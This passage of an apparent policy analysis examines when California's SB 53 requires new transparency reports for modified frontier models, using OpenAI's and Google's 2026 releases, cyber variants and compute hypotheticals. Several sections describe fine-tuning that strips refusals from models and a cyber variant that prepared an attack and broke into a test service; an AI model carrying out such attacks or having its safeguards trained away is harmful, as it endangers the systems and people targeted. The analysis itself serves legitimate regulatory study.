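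| OpenAI | For models under the EU AI Act, grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks is materially weaker; the results of optional light-touch evaluations | A check every six months, with three exceptions | Nobody named for report updates | Not directly |
| xAI (2026) | The results of optional evaluations after an updated release, a serious incident, a riskier use or a change in the case for accepting the risks | A full assessment at least once a year | Nobody named in the rules on evaluations | Only indirectly |

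A developer could use its risk thresholds to judge modifications, but a threshold for deployment makes a poor trigger for reports. xAI's 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before it could be deployed. An update that raised the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 would leave the model acceptable to its developer, but readers of the last report would want to know about the fourfold increase. The section on accepting risks in xAI's 2026 framework gives no numerical limit of this kind.

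Companies could be more specific. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer that must satisfy both the EU code and SB 53. The developer runs short tests whenever a model's effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools, among other occasions. Effective compute usually means computing power adjusted for better training methods, so a more efficient algorithm counts as extra computing. The post-training rule covers many changes that the doubling rule alone would miss. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need another 2 × 10^26 to trigger the doubling rule, but a much shorter round of post-training can change its behavior.

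The template is vaguer about publication. The developer updates its reports after "material changes to the systemic risk landscape", which leaves about as much room for judgment as SB 53 does. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the rules it draws on. The template also leaves a blank where a company should justify its trigger points, and without that justification an outsider would have little basis to judge whether a doubling is too coarse or too fine.

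A company also needs to know who makes this decision. Meta is fairly clear about this, since it makes its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for preparedness reports. OpenAI makes one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53 and gives its lawyers oversight of changes to the framework, but it does not assign the decision about a modified model to any person or committee. At Google DeepMind, according to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and separate reviews cover applications built on the models. Such a forum could easily check whether each release needs a report, but it would be less useful for an update that the company did not treat as a release and so never brought to it.

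The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, criticizes company frameworks more broadly. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear decision authority. The lack of numbers is more forgivable for modifications than for some other risks, since nobody has found a good measure of how much a model has changed, but a company can still name the person who decides whether it has changed enough.

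In its framework, OpenAI satisfies the half of (a)(6) about changes to the framework itself but neglects the half about modified models. It lists who may propose changes to the framework, promises an assessment at least every 12 months, and names developments that could prompt a revision, including new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The Attorney General could argue that the framework is incomplete because it has no comparable explanation of how OpenAI decides that a model has changed enough. OpenAI could reply that its rules on Model Reports and light-touch evaluations, read together, describe how it decides. The reply is plausible, but a reader has to piece the method together from rules written largely for another law.

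### How much new assessment a report must contain

A developer's framework affects the content of a report as well as its timing. The risk summaries cover only assessments conducted "pursuant to" the framework, and section 22757.12(c)(2) does not separately require a new assessment whenever the developer modifies a model. If the framework makes testing after an update optional, a developer could be required to produce a new report but have little new to include.

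A company might promise one full assessment a year and optional smaller evaluations in between, as xAI does. If it completes the full assessment in March and substantially modifies the model in October without running a smaller evaluation, it must publish a report in October with the current release date and intended uses. But the only assessment it can summarize is the one from March, which covered an earlier version of the model.

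Whether such a report would be adequate is debatable. The statute refers to assessments of risks "from the frontier model", which most naturally means the version the developer is deploying. On that reading, the March summary describes a relevant assessment only if the company has reason to think the results still apply. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model", so a company should not deploy a modified version without considering its risks. But it could review the old results, decide they still hold, and report that conclusion without testing the new version.

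The problem would be worse if a court disagreed with a developer about what is substantial. Suppose Meta classed an update as non-material, kept the model's old risk rating and published nothing, and a court later decided that the modification was substantial. Meta would have owed a report before or at deployment. But its framework would not have required a new assessment, so even a report published on time might have contained only the old rating and the reason for keeping it. A court could rule that a report was due, but it would be harder for it to make up for the missing tests.

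Many companies will publish more than the minimum, and SB 53 encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. A thin report would also show customers and rival companies that a developer had changed the model and relied on old results, because a developer that had run no new tests could not truthfully describe any.

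## Does further training trigger a new report?

A developer that uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on a released model has modified it. On the best reading of SB 53, the developer must publish a new transparency report only if its last one has become inaccurate or incomplete in a way that matters to readers. OpenAI made changes of almost every size to its models in 2026 and published documentation for most of them. Its choices are only weak evidence of what the law requires, because it was already publishing system cards before SB 53 took effect and some of its smaller models may fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

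### Successors and updated versions

A much more capable successor is the easiest case. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No report on an earlier OpenAI model could have described this capability. OpenAI had to publish a report whether it pre-trained Astra from scratch, which would make it a new model, or built it from older weights, which would make it a substantially modified one.

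An update that keeps the old name is a harder case. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the earlier versions, so for a while two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, labels them the "July" and "August" versions.

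OpenAI tested the August versions for dangerous capabilities and gave them the same ratings as the July ones: "High" for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity, and below High for the ability to improve AI systems. On biology, each updated model exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High on three of four tests. A large developer must summarize the results of its assessments, and the July results came from different weights, so readers could not have known that the ratings still held until OpenAI ran the tests again. This counts against treating a modification as substantial only when it changes a risk rating. Under that reading, OpenAI would not have needed to report on this update.

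The card gives less useful information about how much the models changed. Sol scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and its rate of factual errors was roughly 60 percent lower. It did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. These comparisons are with the model that Sol replaced in ChatGPT, so they don't show how much the August Sol differed from the July Sol. They also concern harms outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

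OpenAI continued this practice in the autumn, publishing a card for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on resistance to misuse, health, and obeying restrictions. OpenAI updated Luna again on 29 October, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the existing card for that update. The page also lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for Astra.

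A developer can satisfy SB 53 with an addendum, without rewriting the parts of the main card that are still true. Together, the main card and the addendum must give every required item for the version being deployed, including its release date. If the addendum covers only what improved, readers can't tell whether the old risk results still apply.

### Variants for coding and cybersecurity

Developers also train models for particular kinds of work. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and published its system card the same day. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the broader reasoning and knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) later noted that there was no general GPT-5.3 Thinking model, so OpenAI could not have relied on a card for one.

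The GPT-5.3-Codex results also show how a small gain can change a risk rating. OpenAI used three kinds of cybersecurity test. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking puzzles. On 34 of 40 challenges based on real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 percent, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for a High rating, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three kinds of test. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but rated it High as a precaution. The change was substantial on almost any reading, even though scores on two of the three tests barely moved. The later dispute over this release was about its safeguards.

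GPT-5.4-Cyber is a better example of a variant made from an existing model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026) describes it as "a version of GPT‑5.4" fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities and fewer restrictions. It refuses legitimate security work less often and can help analysts check compiled software for weaknesses without its source code. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking 40 days earlier. The announcement doesn't mention a separate card for the Cyber variant, though OpenAI may have published one.

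OpenAI could hardly deny that the variant was a modified version of an existing model, since it described it in nearly those words. The modification also looks substantial, because the GPT-5.4 card does not describe the added capabilities, and the intended uses and conditions of use had changed. The model was still modified even though OpenAI gave access only to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

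GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed on 7 May, is a closer case. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the two models responded when asked to try an attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 declined and offered a defensive check, even with the looser safeguards OpenAI gives verified defenders, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and broke into a test service. This announcement mentions no separate card either.

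OpenAI has a reasonable argument that such a variant needs no new assessment of its capabilities. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI explained that it counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it did the same for GPT-5.5, it rated the model as if it could do whatever it refused to do, so training the model to refuse less would not change the rating. OpenAI could add that it checks users' identities and monitors for misuse, which may offset the extra risk.

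SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also helps OpenAI a little. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a security professional who directs the model closely provides that oversight. But a report must also summarize the other steps the developer took under its framework. If the GPT-5.5 report describes refusals as a protection, it is wrong about a variant that no longer refuses. OpenAI therefore probably had to publish a report on GPT-5.5-Cyber if SB 53 treats the variant's limited release as a deployment, though that report could have repeated most of GPT-5.5's capability results.

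Later cyber variants were more than permissive copies of their parent models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained for exploit development, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber at turning known flaws into working attacks. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a "major leap in security research" and linked to a system card for the new model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, described it as a version of GPT-6 Astra, so this variant received its own card even though its parent already had one.

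| Release in 2026 | What changed | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | A coding model that combined the strengths of two earlier models | Its own system card |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | More cyber capability and fewer refusals | No card mentioned in the announcement |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | Mainly fewer refusals | No card mentioned in the announcement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, 6 August | New versions under the old names | A new card for both |
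| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October | New versions under the old names | A new card for both |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October | A further update | An addendum |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | More capability at finding and fixing flaws | Its own system card |

### Small fixes to tone and refusals

The smallest updates are the hardest to classify, because a developer may not know what else it has changed. GPT-5.5 Instant started with a full card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 5 May, which described it as the first Instant model OpenAI treated as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. On 28 May, OpenAI updated the model's style and removed canvas, a separate workspace for writing and coding. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reported that OpenAI moved those functions into the chat itself. If nothing else changed, the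 5 May card was still accurate about everything SB 53 requires, and OpenAI owed no new report.

Another update followed on 24 June. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) lists less formulaic formatting and better local shopping results, which are plainly minor. It also lists better use of earlier turns in a conversation and better handling of complex instructions, which are useful for planning a dinner but also for working through a long laboratory procedure. Whether the June update was substantial depends on how much these abilities improved, which a short list of features can't establish.

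Six weeks later, OpenAI published some test results for the "June Update" when it used that version as the point of comparison in the card for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned in that card that its figures for older models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. A card can therefore become slightly out of date while the model keeps its name. A slight difference in a score doesn't make a modification substantial, but a developer has to rerun the test to know that the difference is slight.

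Changes to refusals call for more caution than changes to tone. Suppose a model refuses too many harmless chemistry questions from students, and its developer fine-tunes it to answer them. If the model still refuses to help with weapons, the old report remains accurate and the developer doesn't owe a new one. But if the training also weakens the refusals that the report describes as a safeguard, the developer owes a new report, even though it only meant to make the model answer the students.

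### Why computing power is a poor measure of risk

OpenAI's tests show how much refusals can vary between closely related models. One test in the GPT-5.3-Codex card has multiple-choice questions about all five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, and did not publish it, so that models could not learn the answers in training. The questions require practical knowledge that people outside the field would struggle to find.

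GPT-5.2-Thinking refused, or gave only a safe partial answer, on 30 percent of these questions. The rate was 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 6 percent for the older GPT-5.1-Codex, and 8.3 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI attributed an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-Thinking's score to its refusals, so the lower score did not mean it knew less biology.

OpenAI compared finished models rather than running a controlled experiment on fine-tuning. It did not isolate the training that caused the difference or report how many operations that training took. The gap appeared only on this test, and every model refused less than 4 percent of the time on the other evaluations. The GPT-5.5-Cyber examples show that training can change a model's answer to a dangerous request without changing its capability much, but a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

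A developer may need very little training to change a model's behavior. Legislative staff cited a fraction of about one part in 65 million for SB 1047, which would be about 6 × 10^18 operations for a model trained with 4 × 10^26. Most updates would use far more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch every important change in refusals would also catch nearly every trivial one.

### Hypothetical 1: A frontier model gets 5 percent more training

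Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, publishes a report on it, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. The model was a frontier model before the update and, with a total of 4.2 × 10^26 operations, still is one. SB 53's counting rule determines only whether the model is a frontier model, not whether the update requires a new report.

Whether the 5 percent increase is a substantial change depends on what the developer used the extra training for. The old report probably still holds if the training made the model's answers shorter, but the developer probably owes a new one if it made the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Teaching the model Vietnamese and Swahili would make the list of supported languages wrong, and every developer's report includes that list.

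The percentage also depends on what the developer compares the new training with. If the developer originally used 1 × 10^25 operations for post-training, the same 5 percent update triples total post-training to 3 × 10^25.

### Hypothetical 2: An update takes a model past 10^26 for the first time

Another developer has been selling a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. It had no duty to report on the model because that was below the threshold. The developer then adds 3 × 10^25 operations of further training, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and releases the result under the same name.

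The better reading is that a model that first crosses the threshold in an update is a "new frontier model", and that the report is due when the developer deploys it. The model cannot be a modified version of an existing frontier model, because no frontier model existed before the update, so SB 53 requires a report only if the model counts as new. The developer could object that customers have known the product for a year and that only its legal status is new. But then the model would escape the report that an identical model would need if its developer had trained it in one go.

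On that reading, the amount of further training doesn't matter if it takes the model over the threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold after 2 × 10^24 more, an increase of about 2 percent, and the developer owes a report even if users notice no difference. A developer close to the threshold therefore needs to keep a running total of the operations used. If it planned the extra training from the start, it was already a frontier developer when it began the original run.

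Operations are also counted separately for each model. Suppose the developer instead makes five variants of its 8 × 10^25 model and spends 1 × 10^25 operations on each. It has used 1.3 × 10^26 operations altogether, but each variant's own total is only 9 × 10^25, so none of the five is a frontier model.

### Hypothetical 3: A small model learns from a large one

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 4 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 2 × 10^25. The student's own training is far below the threshold, but if the teacher's training also counts, the total is 4.2 × 10^26 operations and the student is a frontier model.

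The text favors counting the student alone. The rule includes the "original training run" and later modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The student has its own weights and its own original run, and the developer has not modified the teacher by collecting its answers. The bill's history also supports this reading. Late amendments excluded foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The final law merely encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, so the Legislature expected that one company might have both covered and uncovered models.

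A court might reasonably count the computing power the teacher used to write the student's training data, since the developer used that computing power to train the student. This would seldom change the result. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it produces. A teacher with a trillion weights would therefore use 2 × 10^24 operations to write a trillion tokens, bringing the student's total to 2.2 × 10^25. The teacher would have to write about 40 trillion tokens to bring the student up to the threshold.

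The answer would be different if the developer made the small model by removing parts of the large one and then training what was left. The small model would then contain weights from the large run, and the large model would be a "preceding foundation model" in the ordinary sense. Its 4 × 10^26 operations should count, even if the small model were the same size as a distilled student.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argued that leaving out the teacher's computing power would create a loophole. A student can rival its teacher with much less training, so a company could train a large model, distill it, and sell a smaller model that has frontier capabilities but is not covered by SB 53. If the company never deployed the teacher, it would not have to publish a transparency report on either model. Curl suggested that California's Department of Technology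 may need to count the teacher's computing power, and wrote that the Department can update the definition. But under the enacted text, reproduced by AGORA, the Department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, so closing this loophole would take a new law.

### Hypothetical 4: An outside firm fine-tunes an open-weight model

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Suppose a developer releases one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes a proper report. An unrelated firm downloads the model, uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune it (0.005 percent of the original computing power), and sells a version that refuses far fewer dangerous requests.

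Before the bill passed, the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson worried in *More on SB 53* (2025) that the original developer might owe a report for this change, because the bill required reports on substantially modified versions without specifying who had to modify them. He pointed out that the original developer might be fined even though it may not know the new version exists and would have trouble getting information from an uncooperative or anonymous modifier. Like the trade groups, he wanted the bill to exclude changes by unaffiliated parties, but the Legislature did not add his proposed sentence.

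The definition of "deploy" mostly resolves this worry. The duty to report falls on whoever makes the modified version available to others, which here is the outside firm. The original developer made only the original model available, and it could not meet a deadline set by a release it didn't know about. If it later offered the firm's version on its own service, it would be deploying that version and might have to report it.

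A developer may fine-tune a model on its own computers at a customer's request and then give that customer access to the result. Because the developer did the modifying and made the result available to a third party, the law could be read literally to require a public report on every substantial customization, including private ones. The Legislature probably didn't have private customizations in mind, but the definition of "deploy" has no exception for them.

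The original developer still has some responsibility for what others might do to its model. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "modification", and a large developer must assess foreseeable risks from its deployment. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to refuse less is easy to foresee, so a careful developer would assess that risk before releasing the weights and summarize the assessment in its first report. OpenAI cautions in its August card that fine-tuning could bring out abilities its tests did not find, even in models whose weights it keeps private.

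The outside firm's own duties are more contested. Chilson wrote that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations under the bill. A business with more than $500 million in revenue could therefore avoid becoming a large frontier developer by licensing a model and customizing it. He expected this to become common and predicted that California would then try to regulate those businesses too. A commenter on the post objected that nothing in the bill says fine-tuners are exempt. The commenter pointed out that the counting rule includes the original training run, and asked why that run would not count for the firm doing the fine-tuning.

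A fine-tuned version of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is probably still a frontier model, because its training includes the original run. Most summaries of the law count compute this way. The Future of Privacy Forum described the threshold as cumulative. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes any later modifications "applied to the model", a paraphrase that omits the statute's reference to the developer who applies them.

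But Chilson is probably right about the firm. A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The outside firm used 10^22 operations, and someone else used the rest. If the original run counted as the firm's own, the quoted words would add almost nothing, because every frontier model has passed the threshold by definition. The definition of a frontier developer does refer back to the counting rule, which includes the original run. But that rule determines which training counts, and the definition still depends on how much of that computing power this person used.

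After the law passed, Curl reached a different view, that the statute seems to count the original developer's computing power. He gave the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, despite having little to do with advancing AI. It might also be unable to find out whether it had become one, since Alibaba had not disclosed how much computing power it used. But if the original developer's computing power didn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build products near the frontier on open-weight models and face little oversight.

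Curl's analysis focuses on what makes a model a frontier model and does not discuss the words "the person has used", which make the Airbnb result unlikely. As a compromise, he proposed counting computing power cumulatively but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The Department of Technology could recommend something similar in its first review, due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are harder when training totals are undisclosed.

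Under the current text, nobody has to report on the outside firm's version, because the original developer did not deploy it and the firm that did is not a frontier developer. The same gap can appear when two companies' combined training crosses the threshold. If one publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26.

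Neither Chilson nor Curl discusses one exception. A company that has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, and the report rule applies when it deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", which need not be its own. Such a company would need a report to release a substantially modified version of a rival's open-weight frontier model, while a company that has never trained a frontier model could release the same weights without one.

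## Do new tools, scaffolds or safeguards count as a modification?

A developer can change what a model does without training it further or changing its weights. It can give the model new tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can let the model reason for longer before answering, or run many attempts in parallel and combine the results. It can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the developer's software places before every conversation. It can also add, loosen or remove filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

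A developer that adds a tool, scaffold or safeguard can argue that it did not modify the model at all under SB 53. If that is right, the size of the effect is irrelevant. Fine-tuning plainly modifies a model, so the only dispute there is whether the modification is substantial.

### Is the software around the weights part of the model?

SB 53 defines a model as a "machine-based system", which is the starting point for arguing that new tools, scaffolds or safeguards count as a modification. ChatGPT is a system in the everyday sense, since the prompt, weights, tools and filters all help produce the answer. On this broad reading, a developer that replaces an important part of the system has modified the model.

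The contents of the transparency report also support the broad reading. The report covers intended uses and general restrictions, which often depend on the product built around the model, and a large developer's summaries cover safeguards such as filters. It would be odd to require a developer to describe its safeguards at release and then let it remove them without correcting the description.

The narrow reading treats the model as essentially the trained weights. It relies on the definition of a frontier model, which in the text reproduced by AGORA is one that "was trained using" enough computing power. Training produces weights, not a web browser or a control loop. The counting rule does mention "other material modifications", but those words follow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a rule about computing power used for training. Writing a scaffold uses almost no computing power,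 so counting it would barely change the total.

SB 53 also treats "other software" as separate from the model, both in its definition of deployment and in its exclusion of some harms from catastrophic risk. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that "other software" might mean only the customer's software, since the customer does the combining after a deployment. But the exclusion for harms has no such limit. The reply would also make the boundary of a model depend on who wrote the software, so a coding tool written by the developer would be part of the model even though an identical one sold by an outside company would not.

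The definition of a model fits the narrow reading better than it first appears. Under the definition, a model infers from "the input it receives", which includes system prompts and the search results a tool returns. On the narrow reading, a developer that rewrites the prompt changes the model's input without modifying the model.

SB 53's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, provides further evidence because its definition of "post-training modification" covered much more than changes to the weights. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill also listed a copy of a model "combined with other software" as a separate kind of derivative, and it required developers to explain how their testing dealt with post-training modifications. SB 1047 already used the "machine-based system" wording, which SB 53 kept, to define artificial intelligence in general.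 The drafters of SB 1047 evidently did not rely on that wording to cover scaffolds, because they added express provisions that SB 53 leaves out.

The narrow reading is therefore stronger. A report is due for a modified "version of an existing frontier model", and adding a new scaffold around unchanged weights does not change the version. The weakness of this reading is that a developer could greatly extend what its product can do without having to publish a new report. A court that saw a dangerous example might give more weight to the word "system".

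Developers can reduce this problem by testing a model with good scaffolds before its first release, since people can be expected to attach better tools to it later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, commits the company to seeking "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. The aim is to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. A first report based on such tests should stay accurate for longer.

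### How much scaffolds and run-time computing add

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) includes scores for several companies' models under more than one setup. The table compares results for the same underlying model under different setups. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether a model can complete programming and other computer tasks by typing commands, Humanity's Last Exam asks very difficult academic questions, and ARC-AGI-2 uses abstract puzzles. The Gemini 3 Pro comparison on ARC-AGI-2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025), and the Deep Think score for Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

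| Test | Model held fixed | Basic setup | Stronger setup | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.2 | Terminus-2 scaffold, 54.0% | Codex scaffold, 62.2% | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminus-2 scaffold, 64.7% | Codex scaffold, 77.3% | 12.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No tools, 33.2% | Search and code, 49.0% | 15.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | No tools, 40.0% | Search and code, 53.1% | 13.1 |
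| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No tools, 44.4% | Search and code, 51.4% | 7.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Ordinary reasoning, 31.1% | Deep Think preview, 45.1% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary reasoning, 77.1% | Deep Think, 84.6% | 7.5 |

A new scaffold can improve performance as much as a new model. With the Terminus-2 scaffold, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the Terminal-Bench score by 10.7 points. Keeping GPT-5.3-Codex and switching to OpenAI's Codex scaffold raised it by another 12.6 points. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, but on the narrow reading, a developer that changed only the scaffold would not need to publish anything.

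These comparisons are not controlled, because the higher Terminal-Bench scores are the best results developers reported with scaffolds they chose, and other settings may have differed too. The gains also vary a good deal between models, so it is hard to predict from one model how much a tool will help another.

Mowshowitz reported that the Deep Think preview, which uses more computing at run time, scored 14 points higher than ordinary Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 but cost about 100 times as much. None of this extra computing counts toward SB 53's threshold, which measures only training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a GovAI technical report, argues that the shift toward run-time computing is a new paradigm rather than a continuation of the era when developers mainly scaled up training.

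A new reasoning mode can raise a model's puzzle scores without making it more dangerous. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to help with cyberattacks, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think mode than without it, after accounting for the cost of the extra computing. Google DeepMind found no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable at this work, even when it used a great deal of computing. A developer therefore has to test a new reasoning mode for each kind of risk, because general benchmark scores can be misleading.

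Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that companies should measure a model's abilities across a range of run-time budgets from the start. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a conference talk, he proposes replacing single scores with curves that show how performance rises with computing, and revising companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. In posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), Brown suggested asking how well a model would do with a really good scaffold and $1,000 of computing. If companies tested this way, he argued, a new reasoning mode would probably not change the safety assessment much, because anyone willing to build a scaffold could already get similar results.

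Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in part. He argued that if a company's new scaffold is no better than what outsiders could already build, the company should have tested the original model with something similar. If the scaffold is appreciably better, it needs its own tests. He also noted that much of the difficulty of spending $1,000 usefully on one question is working out how to do it. When a company offers this at the press of a button, people who could not have built the scaffold themselves can use it.

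This is a good objection to relying only on the first report. A test budget chosen at release may prove too low, and engineers may invent a scaffold nobody anticipated. SB 53 does not require developers to publish Brown's curves, or to retest an old model when someone finds a better way to use it.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade

Google's Deep Think shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell new software from a new model. Google documented Deep Think much as it would a separate model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think dated 1 August 2025. The company trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The Decoder reported that "exceptional differences" from earlier models had triggered a comprehensive safety review.

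Google took a different approach with the next generation, describing Deep Think in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) as "an optional setting" that improves problem-solving at run time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google was still testing Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety before a full release. The model card reported that tests for severe risks in Deep Think mode gave results consistent with those for the ordinary model.

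Google announced an improved version of Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications* (2026). Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it that day, and selected researchers, engineers and businesses could apply for API access. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called it an upgrade to a "specialized reasoning mode" and reported a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, up from about 45 percent for the preview. The announcement gave no safety test results and did not mention a new underlying model.

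Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, publicly asked whether he had missed the system card. According to Mowshowitz, Google corrected an initial statement, then said its framework did not technically require anything further for the increase in capability. It also said it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them soon.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, on 19 February. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" that made the Deep Think results possible. Google DeepMind's later page on Deep Think describes the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro" and lists the 84.6 percent result under the name Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. The underlying model had therefore changed by 12 February, before Google announced the change.

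| Date | Release | ARC-AGI-2 score | Safety documentation from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | A model card and a longer report on severe risks |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 45.1% | Covered by the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| 12 February 2026 | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | No new card in Google's index |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | A new card, with most tests for severe risks run in Deep Think mode |

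The new model seems, from the scores, to have mattered more than the reasoning mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think scored 32 points higher than the old preview with it, and turning on Deep Think added another 7.5 points. People who saw the nearly 40-point jump on 12 February could reasonably have credited the reasoning software, because Google had presented the upgrade that way.

Suppose Google kept Gemini 3 Pro's weights and improved only the software. It would not have needed a new report under the narrow reading of SB 53, however large the improvement. Under the broad reading, it would have needed one on 12 February if the improvement was substantial.

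Because the underlying model had changed, under both readings Deep Think's upgrade deployed either a new model or a modified version of Gemini 3 Pro. If the models exceeded 10^26 operations, which Google's cards do not confirm, a new model would have needed a report on 12 February, while a modified version would have needed one only if the modification was substantial. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card describes that model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which favors treating it as a modified version, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro card states that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of any earlier model.

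The safety results support both sides of the argument about what counts as "substantial". Google found that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached any of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. If a modification is substantial only when it changes the risk rating, the November card was enough.

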